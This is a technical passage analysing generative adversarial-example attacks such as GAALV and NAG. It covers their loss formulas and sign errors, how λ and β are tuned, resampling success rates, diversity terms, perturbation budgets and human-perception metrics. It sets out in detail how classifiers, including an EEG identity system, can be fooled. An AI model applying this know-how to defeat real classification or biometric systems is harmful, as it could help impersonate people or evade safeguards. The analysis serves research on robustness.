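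Minimising the sum therefore no longer raises a lower bound on the likelihood of any data. A lower total on new images means a higher lower bound on their likelihood for a VAE, but for GAALV it means only a better combination of margin, distance and KL under the chosen weights. Totals from runs with different λ or β are not comparable, and success rate and distance are much more informative about an attack.

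The sum still has a probabilistic interpretation. Since exp(−ℓ/β) lies between 0 and 1, we can treat it as the probability, given the code, of an invented event, "the attack is good enough". The negative of the sum, divided by β, is then a lower bound on the log-probability of that event. At β = 1, the failed code with ℓ = 0.58 would have a 0.56 probability of being good enough, so this probability is very different from a measured success rate.

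Bose and colleagues describe the link more loosely, saying that the objective closely resembles a VAE's, with an adversarial loss in place of the usual cross-entropy and Δ as the reconstruction error. Other designs do model the data. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) uses a conditional VAE to generate whole texts of a desired class, and adds an adversarial loss to steer it towards texts that the target model misclassifies.

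### Signs in the published formulas

None of the three papers on this generator prints the objective with the signs used above. The DAGAER paper and the workshop paper on graphs subtract the distance and add the KL term. The GAALV paper, a revision of the DAGAER paper, subtracts both. With L for the misclassification loss, and leaving out the average over the batch, the formulas are

L − λ · Δ + KL (DAGAER and the workshop paper) and

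L − λ · (Δ + KL) (GAALV).

In the workshop paper, Bose and colleagues state that they minimise this objective with stochastic gradient descent. If Δ is a distance, minimising either formula favours larger changes to the input. Doubling the distance in the worked example from 0.8 to 1.6, with the margin and the KL term unchanged, gives:

| Objective | Distance 0.8 | Distance 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| L + λΔ + KL | 0.748 | 0.828 |
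| L − λΔ + KL | 0.588 | 0.508 |
| L − λ(Δ + KL) | 0.403 | 0.323 |

As printed, both formulas fall by 0.08 although the attack has become worse. The misclassification loss cannot go below zero, so once the target model misclassifies x', training could lower the sum only by moving x' further away or, in the GAALV version, by raising the KL term. Only the valid pixel range would limit the distance.

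Subtracting Δ, as the DAGAER and workshop version does, would be correct if Δ were a true similarity, larger for closer inputs. The papers do call Δ a similarity function and speak of "maximizing the similarity". But they also require the "distance" Δ(x, x') to be small, and their hyperparameter tables give the L2 distance as the similarity function.

That reading does not fix the GAALV formula, because the KL term also has a minus sign there. Bose and colleagues say that the KL term keeps the samples from collapsing onto one code. Subtracting it would encourage that collapse, since the KL term grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero. For 50 dimensions with μ = 0 and σ = 0.01, it is about 205, which would lower the objective by 20.5 at λ = 0.1. The formula would make sense as a quantity to maximise if L also had a minus sign, so the error may come from a half-finished switch from minimising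 to maximising.

The experiments point to the same intended sign for the distance. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, Bose and colleagues found that a larger λ led to fewer changed words and a lower success rate. A positive penalty on distance has this effect, while a negative one should have the opposite. Their CIFAR-10 perturbations are also faint enough that they magnified them tenfold for display. The convention that matches the stated purpose of every term is therefore

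L + λ · Δ + β · KL.

The weight of the KL term is uncertain. It is 1 in the DAGAER and workshop formulas, but the GAALV formula multiplies the term by λ, which was 0.1 for images, 0.05 for text and 0.01 for graphs. In the worked example, the GAALV formula gives 0.597 once its signs are corrected, and the formula with a weight of 1 gives 0.748. The DAGAER and GAALV papers report identical success rates on CIFAR-10, IMDB and the graphs, which suggests that they describe the same runs. If they do, at most one of the two weights can be right. Both papers say that the code will be made public, which would show which weight was used.

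### Choosing λ

Bose and colleagues tuned their hyperparameters on the same training and validation splits they used for the target classifiers. Their values of λ do not carry over to other settings, because λ depends on the units of both the distance and the scores. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while a 200-word review with 300 numbers per word has 60,000. Multiplying all of a target model's scores by ten leaves its predictions unchanged but makes every margin ten times larger, so λ and β must also be ten times larger to keep the same balance.

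Suppose a clean image has a margin of 2 that falls by g for every unit of L2 distance, so the attack succeeds at a distance of 2/g. Up to that distance, each extra unit changes the sum by λ − g, so the sum is lowest at the boundary if λ is below g and at the clean image if λ is above g. Changing λ therefore affects the best perturbation for a single image only when λ crosses g. With g = 1, the best perturbation has a length of 2 at both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, and a length of 0 at λ = 1.1.

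Images differ in g, so raising λ stops the attack on more of them, starting with those whose margins fall most slowly. This would produce the trade-off between success and amount of change seen in the IMDB experiment, although a real generator shares its weights across inputs and cannot treat each one separately. A squared distance would make the transition gradual. The papers describe Δ as an L2 distance or norm, but the hyperparameter tables list λ as an "L2 regularization coefficient", which often refers to a squared norm, so a replication should test both.

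If λ is too small, the objective does little to limit the perturbation. The success rate may be high, but some of the changed inputs may no longer have their original label and so are not adversarial examples. If λ is too large, the decoder outputs zeros, and the only inputs counted as successes are those the target model already misclassified. The KL term then also falls to zero, because the latent code no longer affects the output.

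### Choosing β

The papers report no experiments that vary β, but the objective limits how much information the code can carry. Suppose the misclassification loss and the weighted distance together average 2 when the encoder returns the prior for every input. With the same decoder, the best encoder has a total of at most 2, so its average KL term is at most 2/β. The average KL term is also an upper limit on the information, in nats, that the code carries about the input. At β = 1 the limit is 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, enough to select among about seven perturbations. At β = 0.1 it is 29 bits.

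For images, the choice between DAGAER's β of 1 and GAALV's β of 0.1 could determine whether the generator adapts its perturbation to each image or chooses from a small set of perturbations. As β grows further, the encoder's distribution approaches the prior and the perturbations no longer depend on the image. As β approaches zero, q* concentrates on the codes with the lowest loss and the encoder can shrink σ, so repeated draws may give almost the same perturbation.

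One reasonable procedure is to start with a small β, adjust λ until the distances on a validation set are acceptable, and then raise β until the success rate on the first draw begins to fall. A KL term near zero can mean that either weight is too large. If the perturbations are all close to zero, λ is too large. If they are clearly visible but have the same distribution for every image, the cause is probably β.

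## What the random latent variable contributes

Bose and colleagues credit GAALV with two benefits, fast attacks on new inputs and varied attacks on each input. Only the variety depends on its random code, since any trained generator produces a perturbation in one pass. *The Power of Many* (2025), for example, describes an encoder-decoder that learns to fool a classifier that gets new random weights at the start of every epoch. After training, the generator's own weights stay fixed, and it always gives the same image the same perturbation.

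A generator needs a source of randomness to produce different attacks on the same image. Jang et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, replace the usual deterministic one-pass generator with a random, recursive one and report stronger and more diverse perturbations. Randomness can also enter at the pixel level. The generator in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) takes an image and its label and outputs a mean and standard deviation for each pixel's perturbation.

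Noise that is independent at each pixel has little effect on the target model. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs and weights of size 0.05. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically shifts its score by 0.03, because most of the changes cancel. Moving every input by 0.01 in the worst direction shifts the score by 1.5. A latent code changes many pixels together, so two draws of the code can differ much more in their effect.

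### First attempts on CIFAR-10

The image experiment attacked a classifier based on VGG16, a standard convolutional network. Bose and colleagues averaged the test results over ten runs and allowed one attempt per image:

| Attack | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| GAALV | 92% | 81% |
| GAALV-AE (deterministic) | 97% | 67% |
| PGD | 100% | not reported |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | not reported |

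They define an attack only for inputs that the classifier labels correctly, but do not state whether these percentages exclude misclassified inputs.

GAALV loses 11 points between training images and new ones, while the deterministic network loses 30. One plausible reason is that GAALV's decoder has to succeed on a neighbourhood of codes around each training image, and a new image's code is likely to fall in one of these neighbourhoods. The KL term, which the deterministic version also lacks, may help too by keeping the codes close together.

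The advantage appeared on only some kinds of data. On new film reviews from IMDB, GAALV succeeded on 61% and the deterministic version on 45%. The deterministic version did better on new nodes in two citation networks, succeeding on 93% against GAALV's 91% in Cora and 92% against 82% in CiteSeer.

### Up to 100 further attempts

When GAALV failed on an input, Bose and colleagues drew new codes for it, up to 100 times. They report that 71% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images "could be successfully attacked" after resampling, and that the average "absolute improvement" on IMDB was 60%. On Cora and CiteSeer, the improvements were 36% and 61% respectively when the attack changed the target node's own features, and 47% and 8% when it could change only its neighbours' features (an influencer attack).

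These numbers make sense only as shares of the inputs on which the first attempt had failed. If they were percentage points, the gains would raise the success rate from 61% to 121% on IMDB and from 91% to 127% on Cora. A simpler variant of GAALV started from 20%, which could explain the IMDB figure but not the Cora figure. On CIFAR-10, 71% cannot be the overall success rate because the first attempt had already reached 81%. According to the caption of their resampling plot, they resampled only failed examples.

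On this reading, the CIFAR-10 total is 81% plus 71% of the remaining 19%, or about 94.5%. The same calculation gives the other totals:

| Inputs | GAALV, first attempt | Failures reversed | Implied total | GAALV-AE, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, test | 81% | 71% | 94.5% | 67% |
| IMDB, test | 61% | 60% | 84.4% | 45% |
| Cora, direct, test | 91% | 36% | 94.2% | 93% |
| CiteSeer, direct, test | 82% | 61% | 93.0% | 92% |
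| Cora, influencer, training | 62% | 47% | 79.9% | 60% |
| CiteSeer, influencer, training | 54% | 8% | 57.7% | 52% |

In the direct attacks on nodes, GAALV needed up to 100 extra attempts to finish about one point ahead of a network that had only one attempt.

The CIFAR-10 figures also imply that images differ greatly in difficulty. If every draw had the same 81% chance of success on every image, two further draws would reverse 96% of the failures. If all the failed images were alike, with a chance p per draw, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.71, which gives p of about 1.2%. A mixture is more realistic. Suppose that every draw works on 80% of the images, each draw has a 5% chance of working on another 14.5%, and no draw works on the remaining 5.5%. The first attempt would succeed on 80.7% of the images and resampling would reverse 71% of the failures, close to both reported figures. Many other mixtures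 would fit equally well.

For the difficult images, resampling loses much of its speed advantage. The attacker has to check each draw against the target model, so 100 draws take 100 forward passes through the target, plus those through the decoder. A 50-step PGD search takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes. If the target is available only as a remote service, each check is also a query that the service's operator could notice.

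The totals overstate the random version's advantage because the deterministic version had only one attempt. A fair comparison would give both the same number of attempts. An attacker could get more attempts from the deterministic version by adding noise to its latent code or by training several copies from different initial weights. If two copies each succeeded on 67% of test images and failed independently, at least one would succeed on 89% of them. Their failures would probably overlap, so the real figure would be lower.

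### Random codes as a way of searching

Randomness has another use when the attacker cannot compute gradients through the target. Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, attacked systems that identify people by their EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The attacker alters a recording until the system accepts it as a particular enrolled person's, and sees only whether the system accepted it. One attack uses a VAE with a 32-dimensional code and a decoder that outputs a perturbation of the recording.

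They trained it with REINFORCE, which makes random choices more likely when they earn a high reward, so without random codes there would be no alternatives to compare. The reward was 0.7 for an acceptance plus up to 0.3 for keeping the perturbation small.

The VAE did poorly after 1,000 attempts. On two datasets recorded while people watched rapidly flashed images, the system wrongly accepted 10.3% and 11.1% of unaltered recordings. The VAE lowered these rates to 2.9% and zero, while a simpler attacker, which learned to choose among eight hand-designed perturbations, raised them to 13.5% and 16.2%. Across eight sets of recordings, the system accepted the VAE's attacks more often than unaltered recordings on only one, by 1.6 points. Tapal and Bagley attribute the VAE's failure on the flashed-image data to slow convergence in a 32-dimensional space. However, the VAE did better than the simpler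 attacker against a linear support vector machine, a classifier that learns its own boundary. On the flashed-image data, this classifier accepted 19–20% of the VAE's attacks and about 1% of the simpler attacker's.

### How the randomness can fail

A generator can contain a random draw and still lack useful variety. This can happen in three ways:

| What goes wrong | Several draws for one image | Different images | KL term |
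|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder shrinks σ to zero | same δ | δ can differ | large |
| The decoder receives x as well and ignores z | same δ | δ can differ | falls to zero |
| The encoder returns the prior, and the decoder receives only z | δ can differ | same distribution of δ | zero |

The KL term penalizes the encoder for shrinking σ, in proportion to the term's weight β. With 50 latent dimensions, a σ of 0.01 adds about 205 to the objective at β = 1, more than any improvement in the attack loss could offset, but only about 0.2 at β = 0.001.

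In the VAE literature, a KL term of zero is called posterior collapse. It is the opposite of the collapse onto one code that Bose and colleagues wanted to prevent, and a larger β makes it more likely.

Conditional GANs use an input, such as a sketch, and a random code to generate an output, such as a photograph, but the code often has little or no effect. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, drew several codes for the same input and measured how much the outputs differed with LPIPS, a distance computed from the features of a trained network. For a standard conditional GAN that turned label maps into images, the average distance was 0.01, so the code had almost no effect.

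If the KL term in GAALV reaches zero, the perturbations no longer depend on the image. An attacker can still make repeated attempts, but each one must now use a universal perturbation, a single δ that fools the classifier on most images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that universal perturbations exist for several image classifiers. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a generator can produce one by taking a fixed noise vector as input instead of the image. With a new random vector each time, it could produce a distribution of them. An attack can therefore sometimes succeed despite posterior collapse, but universal perturbations are harder to find because one perturbation has to work across many images and models, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation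 via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*.

### A case with two peaks

A small example shows why the KL term does not guarantee variety. Suppose the input is the number x = 0 and the target model errs whenever |x'| is at least 1. The misclassification loss is max(0, 1 − |x'|). The decoder outputs its code unchanged, so δ = z. The weighted distance is 0.1z², and β is 0.2.

Reweighting the prior by exp(−ℓ/β), as in the ideal encoder q* derived earlier, gives a density proportional to

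exp( −z² − 5 · max(1 − |z|, 0) ).

The exponent is −5 at z = 0 and −1 at z = ±1. The density therefore peaks at z = −1 and z = 1, where it is e⁴ (about 55) times as high as at z = 0. Both directions work equally well, and the ideal encoder uses both.

GAALV's encoder outputs one Gaussian, which cannot cover both peaks without also covering the gap between them. The lowest totals for the objective are:

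| Encoder's distribution | Successful draws | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with two peaks | 57% | 0.33 |
| Best Gaussian centred on zero (σ ≈ 1.11) | 37% | 0.46 |
| Best Gaussian on one side (μ ≈ 1.07, σ ≈ 0.38) | 57% | 0.47 |

The centred Gaussian covers both directions, but most of its draws fail. Draws from the one-sided Gaussian succeed more often but almost never go in the other direction. The two totals are nearly equal, so training could end at either Gaussian, depending on where it started. If β is halved to 0.1, the one-sided Gaussian has the lower total, about 0.34 against 0.46.

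A trained decoder can remove the gap. Suppose it learns to output −1 for every negative code and 1 for every positive code. The encoder can then return the prior, which makes the KL term zero. Every draw succeeds, half in each direction, and the total drops to 0.1. A continuous decoder has to pass through the failing region between −1 and 1, but it can do so over a narrow range of codes. If that range is |z| < 0.05, about 4% of draws fail.

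However, a decoder that outputs 1 for every code also has a total of 0.1, so the objective has the same value whether the generator produces two perturbations or one. The KL term spreads out the codes, but nothing in the objective requires the decoder to give different codes different outputs.

### Rewarding diversity directly

One remedy is to add a reward for the difference between two random perturbations. In the example, let the reward be w times their average distance. A decoder with outputs −1 and 1 gets a reward of w, because half of all pairs are 2 apart, while a constant decoder gets none. Any positive w therefore breaks the tie. But a large w also favors larger perturbations. With outputs −a and a, the total loss is 0.1a² − w·a. At w = 0.3, this is lowest at a = 1.5, although a = 1 would be enough to fool the model.

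*NAG* (Network for Adversary Generation; Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2018) avoided that problem by measuring diversity in the classifier's outputs and placing a hard limit on the perturbation. Its generator receives ten random numbers, each uniform between −1 and 1, and no image, so it is designed to produce universal perturbations. Five layers turn the numbers into a perturbation of 224 × 224 × 3 values, and a final tanh keeps each value within 10 of zero on the 0 to 255 scale. NAG has no encoder and no KL term, and a frozen target classifier takes the place of a GAN's discriminator.

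The loss for one image is

−log(1 − q'(c)) − d( f(x + δ), f(x + δ') ).

Here c is the label the classifier assigns to the clean image, and q'(c) is the probability it assigns to c after the perturbation. The perturbations δ and δ' come from two different codes, and d is the cosine distance between the two lists of class probabilities. Mopuri and colleagues obtain δ' with little extra computation by generating one perturbation for each image in a batch and then shuffling the perturbations so that every image receives a second one.

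If two perturbations both make the classifier label a snake as an otter with near certainty, the cosine distance is close to 0. The distance is close to 1 if one perturbation leads to "otter" and the other to "dome", but also if one leads to "otter" and the other fails, leaving the label "snake". The first part of the loss penalizes such failures. It is 2.3 when the classifier still gives the original label a probability of 0.9, while the diversity part can reduce the loss by at most 1.

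Mopuri and colleagues trained NAG on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 50,000 others. They report the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. This differs from an attack success rate, because an image that the classifier had already misclassified can count too. The first column of percentages averages 100 perturbations per classifier, and the second is for the earlier method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues:

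| Target classifier | NAG | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.4% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 77.6% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.6% | not reported |
| ResNet-152 | 87.2% | 84.0% |

The standard deviation across the 100 perturbations was less than 3 points for every classifier, so most codes give perturbations of about average strength. Fooling rates depend heavily on the amount of training data. Against ResNet-152, NAG's rate was 61.5% with 1,000 training images and 91.2% with 50,000. Zhang and colleagues have since reduced the need for data by varying the model as well as the images during the search. With 500 images, they report an average fooling ratio about 12% higher than the previous best method's.

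NAG's perturbations also fooled classifiers it was not trained against, though less often. A generator trained against VGG-19 had an average fooling rate of 72.6% across all seven classifiers, including VGG-19. A generator trained against four classifiers together had a fooling rate of 76.4% on the other three, compared with 60.2% to 71.3% for generators trained against only one of the four.

The evidence for diversity is weaker than the evidence for fooling. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method produces very similar perturbations from one run to the next, whereas the NAG samples that Mopuri and colleagues show look clearly different from one another. Mopuri and colleagues also counted the labels that the VGG-F classifier assigned to perturbed images. For NAG, 257 labels made up 95% of the predictions, compared with 173 for the earlier method. But the NAG count averages over ten perturbations,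 which can together reach more labels than any one of them. Even a single perturbation can lead the classifier to assign many labels across different images. Mopuri and colleagues credit the diversity term for the wider spread but report no run without it.

*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) points out that batch-level rewards of this kind can increase overall variety while many neighbouring codes still produce the same output. The two-output decoder above is an extreme case. Half of all random pairs of its outputs differ as much as possible, so its score is high, but an attacker who draws 100 codes gets only two distinct attempts.

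Yang and colleagues' remedy is to divide by the distance between the codes. For a generator G, they maximise the average of

‖G(x, z₁) − G(x, z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖.

The term now gives two nearby codes a large reward only if their outputs differ somewhat. Yang and colleagues cap the ratio for each pair, which also limits how much a generator can gain from a sudden change in output between neighbouring codes, but they drop the cap when the outputs are bounded. In the label-map experiment, the term raised the average LPIPS distance from 0.01 to 0.18, and the generated images as a group came closer to real ones. A much larger weight raised the distance only to 0.20 and made the images far less realistic.

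In *Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Kim, Hong and Yoon (2022) adapted this ratio to adversarial perturbations. Their generator receives the image and a code of 16 numbers, so it could learn to ignore the code. They compute the ratio on attention maps, which mark the features that most affect the classifier's answer. With one surrogate model, the perturbations fooled an ensemble of four other classifiers on 85.9% of images, compared with 74.8% when they computed the ratio on pixels. Two perturbations can differ in many pixels and still disturb the same features, so pixel distance is a poor measure of how differently they affect the model.

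Kim and colleagues argue that diversity helps in these experiments because a generator forced to attack different features is less likely to settle on a weakness peculiar to the surrogate. The benefit does not come from retrying failures. Their attack fooled one surrogate slightly less often than the strongest per-input baseline did (96.1% against 98.5%), but fooled the ensemble of other classifiers more often (85.3% against 77.6%). Too much diversity is harmful here as well. Success on the other classifiers generally rose as the weight of the diversity term increased to 1,000, but fell at 10,000.

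### Testing whether the code matters

The most direct test of the latent code's effect is to hold the image fixed, draw many codes and measure the distances between the resulting perturbations relative to their length. Two perturbations of length 0.8 are 0 apart if they are identical and about 1.13 apart if they are orthogonal, as those from restarted per-input searches nearly are. A ratio of distance to length near 1.4 therefore indicates unrelated attacks, and a ratio near zero indicates that the code has little effect.

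A second measurement holds the random draw ε fixed and changes the image. If the perturbations stay the same, the generator is producing universal perturbations. The KL term alone cannot show this, because it is zero both when the decoder ignores the code and when it uses the code without regard to the image. Computing the term for each dimension has the same limitation, because a dimension with a KL term of zero carries no information about the image but may still add variety to the perturbations.

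In an interpolation test, Mopuri and colleagues took ten points on the line between two of NAG's codes and tested each resulting perturbation on all 50,000 images. The fooling rate stayed between 87.3% and 88.2%, while the pattern changed gradually from one perturbation to the other. The visible change matters because a generator whose output didn't depend on its code would also have a constant fooling rate.

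Bose and colleagues report none of these measurements for GAALV and use resampling as evidence of diversity. Resampling does prove that the code has some effect, because identical draws could never turn a failure into a success. But their margin loss leaves many examples close to the boundary between two classes, where a slight change in the perturbation can alter the classifier's prediction. A hundred nearly identical perturbations could therefore succeed on some of the images where the first attempt failed.

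## How the similarity function keeps examples close

The similarity function Δ has to replace a person's judgement during training, because nobody checks that each altered image's true label has stayed the same.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the true label of an image x as O(x), where O is an ideal human labeller. A model f makes a mistake on an altered image x' if f(x') ≠ O(x'). Attack code instead compares f(x') with the clean image's label y, which is valid only if O(x') = y. If a generator turns a handwritten 3 into a readable 5 and the model classifies it as 5, the attack success rate goes up even though the model is right.

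In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) describe two ways a limit of the form Δ(x, x') ≤ ε can fail. The limit is insufficient if some inputs within it look different from x to a person, so it can admit examples whose correct label has changed. It is unnecessary if some inputs beyond it look the same as x, so it excludes attacks that people would not notice.

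### Four ways to impose the limit

Let u be the decoder's raw output and ε the budget.

| Method | Does every example meet the budget? | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty, λ·‖δ‖ | No | Always pulls δ towards zero |
| Penalty beyond a budget, λ·max(‖δ‖ − ε, 0) | No | Zero inside the budget, a pull towards zero outside |
| Bounded output layer, δ = ε·tanh(u) | Yes | Fades as a value nears ±ε |
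| Projection after generation, δ = Π(u) | Yes | Zero for every clipped value, if training includes the projection |

GAALV penalizes the size of the perturbation δ, with weight λ. With the plain L2 norm, the penalty's gradient with respect to δ has length λ whatever the size of δ, while with a squared norm the gradient grows as δ grows. Neither version sets a hard limit on the size of δ.

If the penalty starts at the budget, neither it nor the margin loss has a gradient once the attack works on an image and δ is within the budget, so training does not shrink δ further. Outside the budget, increasing δ still lowers the total loss if each extra unit of distance lowers the margin loss by more than λ. A large λ makes this rare on training images, but the generator can still exceed the budget on a new image.

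With a bounded output layer, the limit holds for any image and any weights. NAG keeps its universal perturbations within 10 levels this way. Clipping x' to the legal pixel range afterwards cannot break an L∞ or L2 limit, because it only moves values back towards the clean image. However, the bounded layer multiplies the gradient by ε·(1 − tanh²u). At u = 3 this factor is about 1% of its value at u = 0, so an output near +ε is slow to change sign during training, even if −ε would be better.

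Clipping u to the range from −ε to ε gives the same guarantee but no gradient for values outside the range. Projection onto an L2 ball rescales the whole perturbation, so the gradient can change the direction of δ but has no component that changes the length of u. PGD avoids both problems because it computes each gradient at a point it has already projected and so never differentiates through the projection.

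An attacker can also train without projection and apply it only to the finished perturbations. Training then has ordinary gradients, but projection may make the attack fail. If an image has a margin of 2 that falls by 1 per unit of distance, a perturbation of length 2 just succeeds. Projecting it to a budget of 1.2 leaves a margin of 0.8, so the attack fails.

Some published objectives combine a penalty with a hard limit. Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, train a VAE-based generator with ‖x − x'‖₂ in its loss and also require that distance to stay below a fixed ε. They want the latent codes to stay close too. Gradient steps do not enforce a condition stated outside the loss, so an implementation still needs a bounded output or a projection.

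### What a budget permits

For a perturbation of n values, the two most common norms are related by

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

A common L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight brightness levels. With n = 3,072, it permits an L2 distance of at most 0.0314 × 55.4, or about 1.74, which δ reaches only if every value changes by the full eight levels. An L2 budget of 1.74, however, permits the largest possible L∞ distance, because it is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, a change with an L2 length of √3 ≈ 1.73. The L2 distance that 8/255 permits also grows with image size, reaching about 16.2 for a 299 × 299 colour photograph.

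GAALV's λ of 0.1 for images means that one unit of classification margin offsets 10 units of L2 distance. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, 10 units is 46 brightness levels per value. The margin loss cannot drop below zero, so the largest distance that could still pay for itself is ten times the clean image's margin. For a margin of 5 that is 50, when an all-black image and an all-white one are only 55.4 apart. The penalty alone therefore sets no tight limit. Once the margin loss reaches zero, the distance term does shrink δ, but where it stops depends on how easily the target model errs. (These figures assume pixel values from 0 to 1. Bose and colleagues do not state the scale.)

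This weakens the comparison between GAALV and the per-input attacks, because the paper reports their CIFAR-10 success rates without a budget or an average distance. PGD's success rate depends directly on its ε. If GAALV's perturbations were larger than PGD's, the eight-point gap on training images understates PGD's lead. GAALV might match PGD at equal distance if its perturbations were smaller. For film reviews, by contrast, Bose and colleagues capped the share of words changed at 15%.

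### Large distance, same label

Shifting an image's contents by one pixel can produce a large L2 or L∞ distance without changing how a person would describe the picture. If the left half of a 32 × 32 image is black and the right half is white, moving the edge one pixel to the right changes 32 pixels, or 96 colour values, by 1 each. The L2 distance is √96, about 9.8, more than five times the 1.74 above, and the L∞ distance is 1. In an image of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the same shift would change every value and give the maximum L2 distance of 55.4.

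The same is true of real photographs. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images, a dog and a horse, that earlier researchers had shifted and rotated slightly to fool a classifier. Both were at least 15.83 from their originals in L2 distance and 0.87 in L∞, and at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed, so any ordinary limit on perturbation size would exclude them.

### Small distance, new label

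Tramèr and colleagues looked for the opposite case, a small edit that changes what the image shows. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their algorithm searched the training set for the nearest image of a different digit, using small rotations and shifts to align the two. It then copied only some of the differences into the original. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

They showed the results to 40 people, each of whom labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. Edits limited to a few pixels succeeded on 55 of the 100 images, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The algorithm succeeded on 21% of images under an L∞ limit of 0.3 and on 37% under a limit of 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, and succeeded on 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

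At a budget of 0.4, then, a changed answer is poor evidence that the model made a mistake, and keeping the original answer can also be a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier that is mathematically proven to keep the correct original label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with the human labels on only about 60% of the automatic edits and 12% of the manual ones. The proof is correct, but the original label is no longer right for many of these edited images.

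The same problem occurs with small objects in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, which changed the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise with the same L2 norm was imperceptible, so an L2 limit that allows this noise also allows the change of object.

They also prove that no simple formula can remove the problem entirely. A distance is aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, anyone could classify every input perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest example. Finding the distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task. A generator needs only a region around each x in which the label stays the same. A small enough budget provides one for any image that is not already on the border between two classes,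 but the region leaves out every shift and rotation of the image.

### What people notice and what they recognise

Researchers have compared pixel norms with human perception in two ways. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how strong a perturbation must be before people notice it. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation on a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. Each photograph had ten perturbation patterns, including one from FGSM and one from PGD. Of 68 people recruited online, 42 passed every attention check.

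Different patterns on the same photograph became noticeable at different distances, so people were not judging by a norm. On the macaw photograph, the median L2 distance at which a pattern became noticeable was about 1,049 for the PGD pattern and 4,402 for a pattern that changed every colour value by the same amount (on the 0 to 255 scale).

A further comparison rules out every p-norm, because p-norms weight all pixels equally and people evidently notice changes to some pixels more than others. If a perturbation changes s values by a levels each, its p-norm is a·s^(1/p). If any p-norm determined what people notice, two patterns with equal s would therefore become noticeable at the same a. On the cat, two patterns each changed 288 red values, and people noticed the change at a median of 37 levels when those values were around the eyes and 62 levels when they were scattered.

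Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure, failed as well. So did earth mover's distance, which compares the overall distribution of pixel values, and distance in the last hidden layer of the classifier Inception V3. At the point where people just noticed each pattern, the hidden-layer distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots on the macaw and 13.6 for the PGD pattern. This gap is to be expected, because PGD had built its pattern to disturb Inception V3. The 3-norm varied least across patterns, but it still varied considerably, and three photographs are too few to recommend it in general.

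The definition of an adversarial example allows people to notice the change, as long as they still give the image the same label. Sharif and colleagues tested how people label such images in three studies with 399 participants. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing among ten classes. The images came from one of three groups: clean images, images designed to fool only the classifier, and images within about the same distance that were designed to fool people as well. The table gives the average share of correct labels.

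| Distance from the clean image | Clean | Fools the classifier | Designed to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last column is a worst case, because a team member drew the MNIST images by hand and, for CIFAR-10, the algorithm was set to lower SSIM. A generator is not trained to do this, but a norm penalty does not prevent the same result. The L∞ row is more worrying for ordinary attacks, because accuracy fell by 12 points even though the algorithm was raising SSIM to keep the images recognisable. Both CIFAR-10 budgets are more than three times as large as 8/255 or its L2 equivalent, so the study does not show that 8/255 is unsafe.

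SSIM would not have been a reliable replacement. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly transformed copy, on a scale where identical images score 1. Two portraits scored 0.95 even though one had a different person's face pasted in.

### Distances learned from human judgements

Learned distances compare what a neural network computes from two images. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which *GreedyPixel* (2025) writes as

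LPIPS(x, x') = Σₗ wₗ/(Hₗ·Wₗ) · Σᵢⱼ ‖ φₗ(x)ᵢⱼ − φₗ(x')ᵢⱼ ‖₂².

φₗ(x)ᵢⱼ is the list of features that layer l computes at position (i, j), scaled to a fixed length. Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of the layer's feature map, and the weights wₗ come from training on human judgements. If a layer computes the features (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other at some position, scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the position contributes 0.08 before weighting. Features of (3, 4) and (6, 8) contribute nothing, because they differ only in strength. LPIPS still compares the same position in both images, so a shift adds to the distance, though a one-pixel shift should matter less in deep layers, where each position covers a larger patch.

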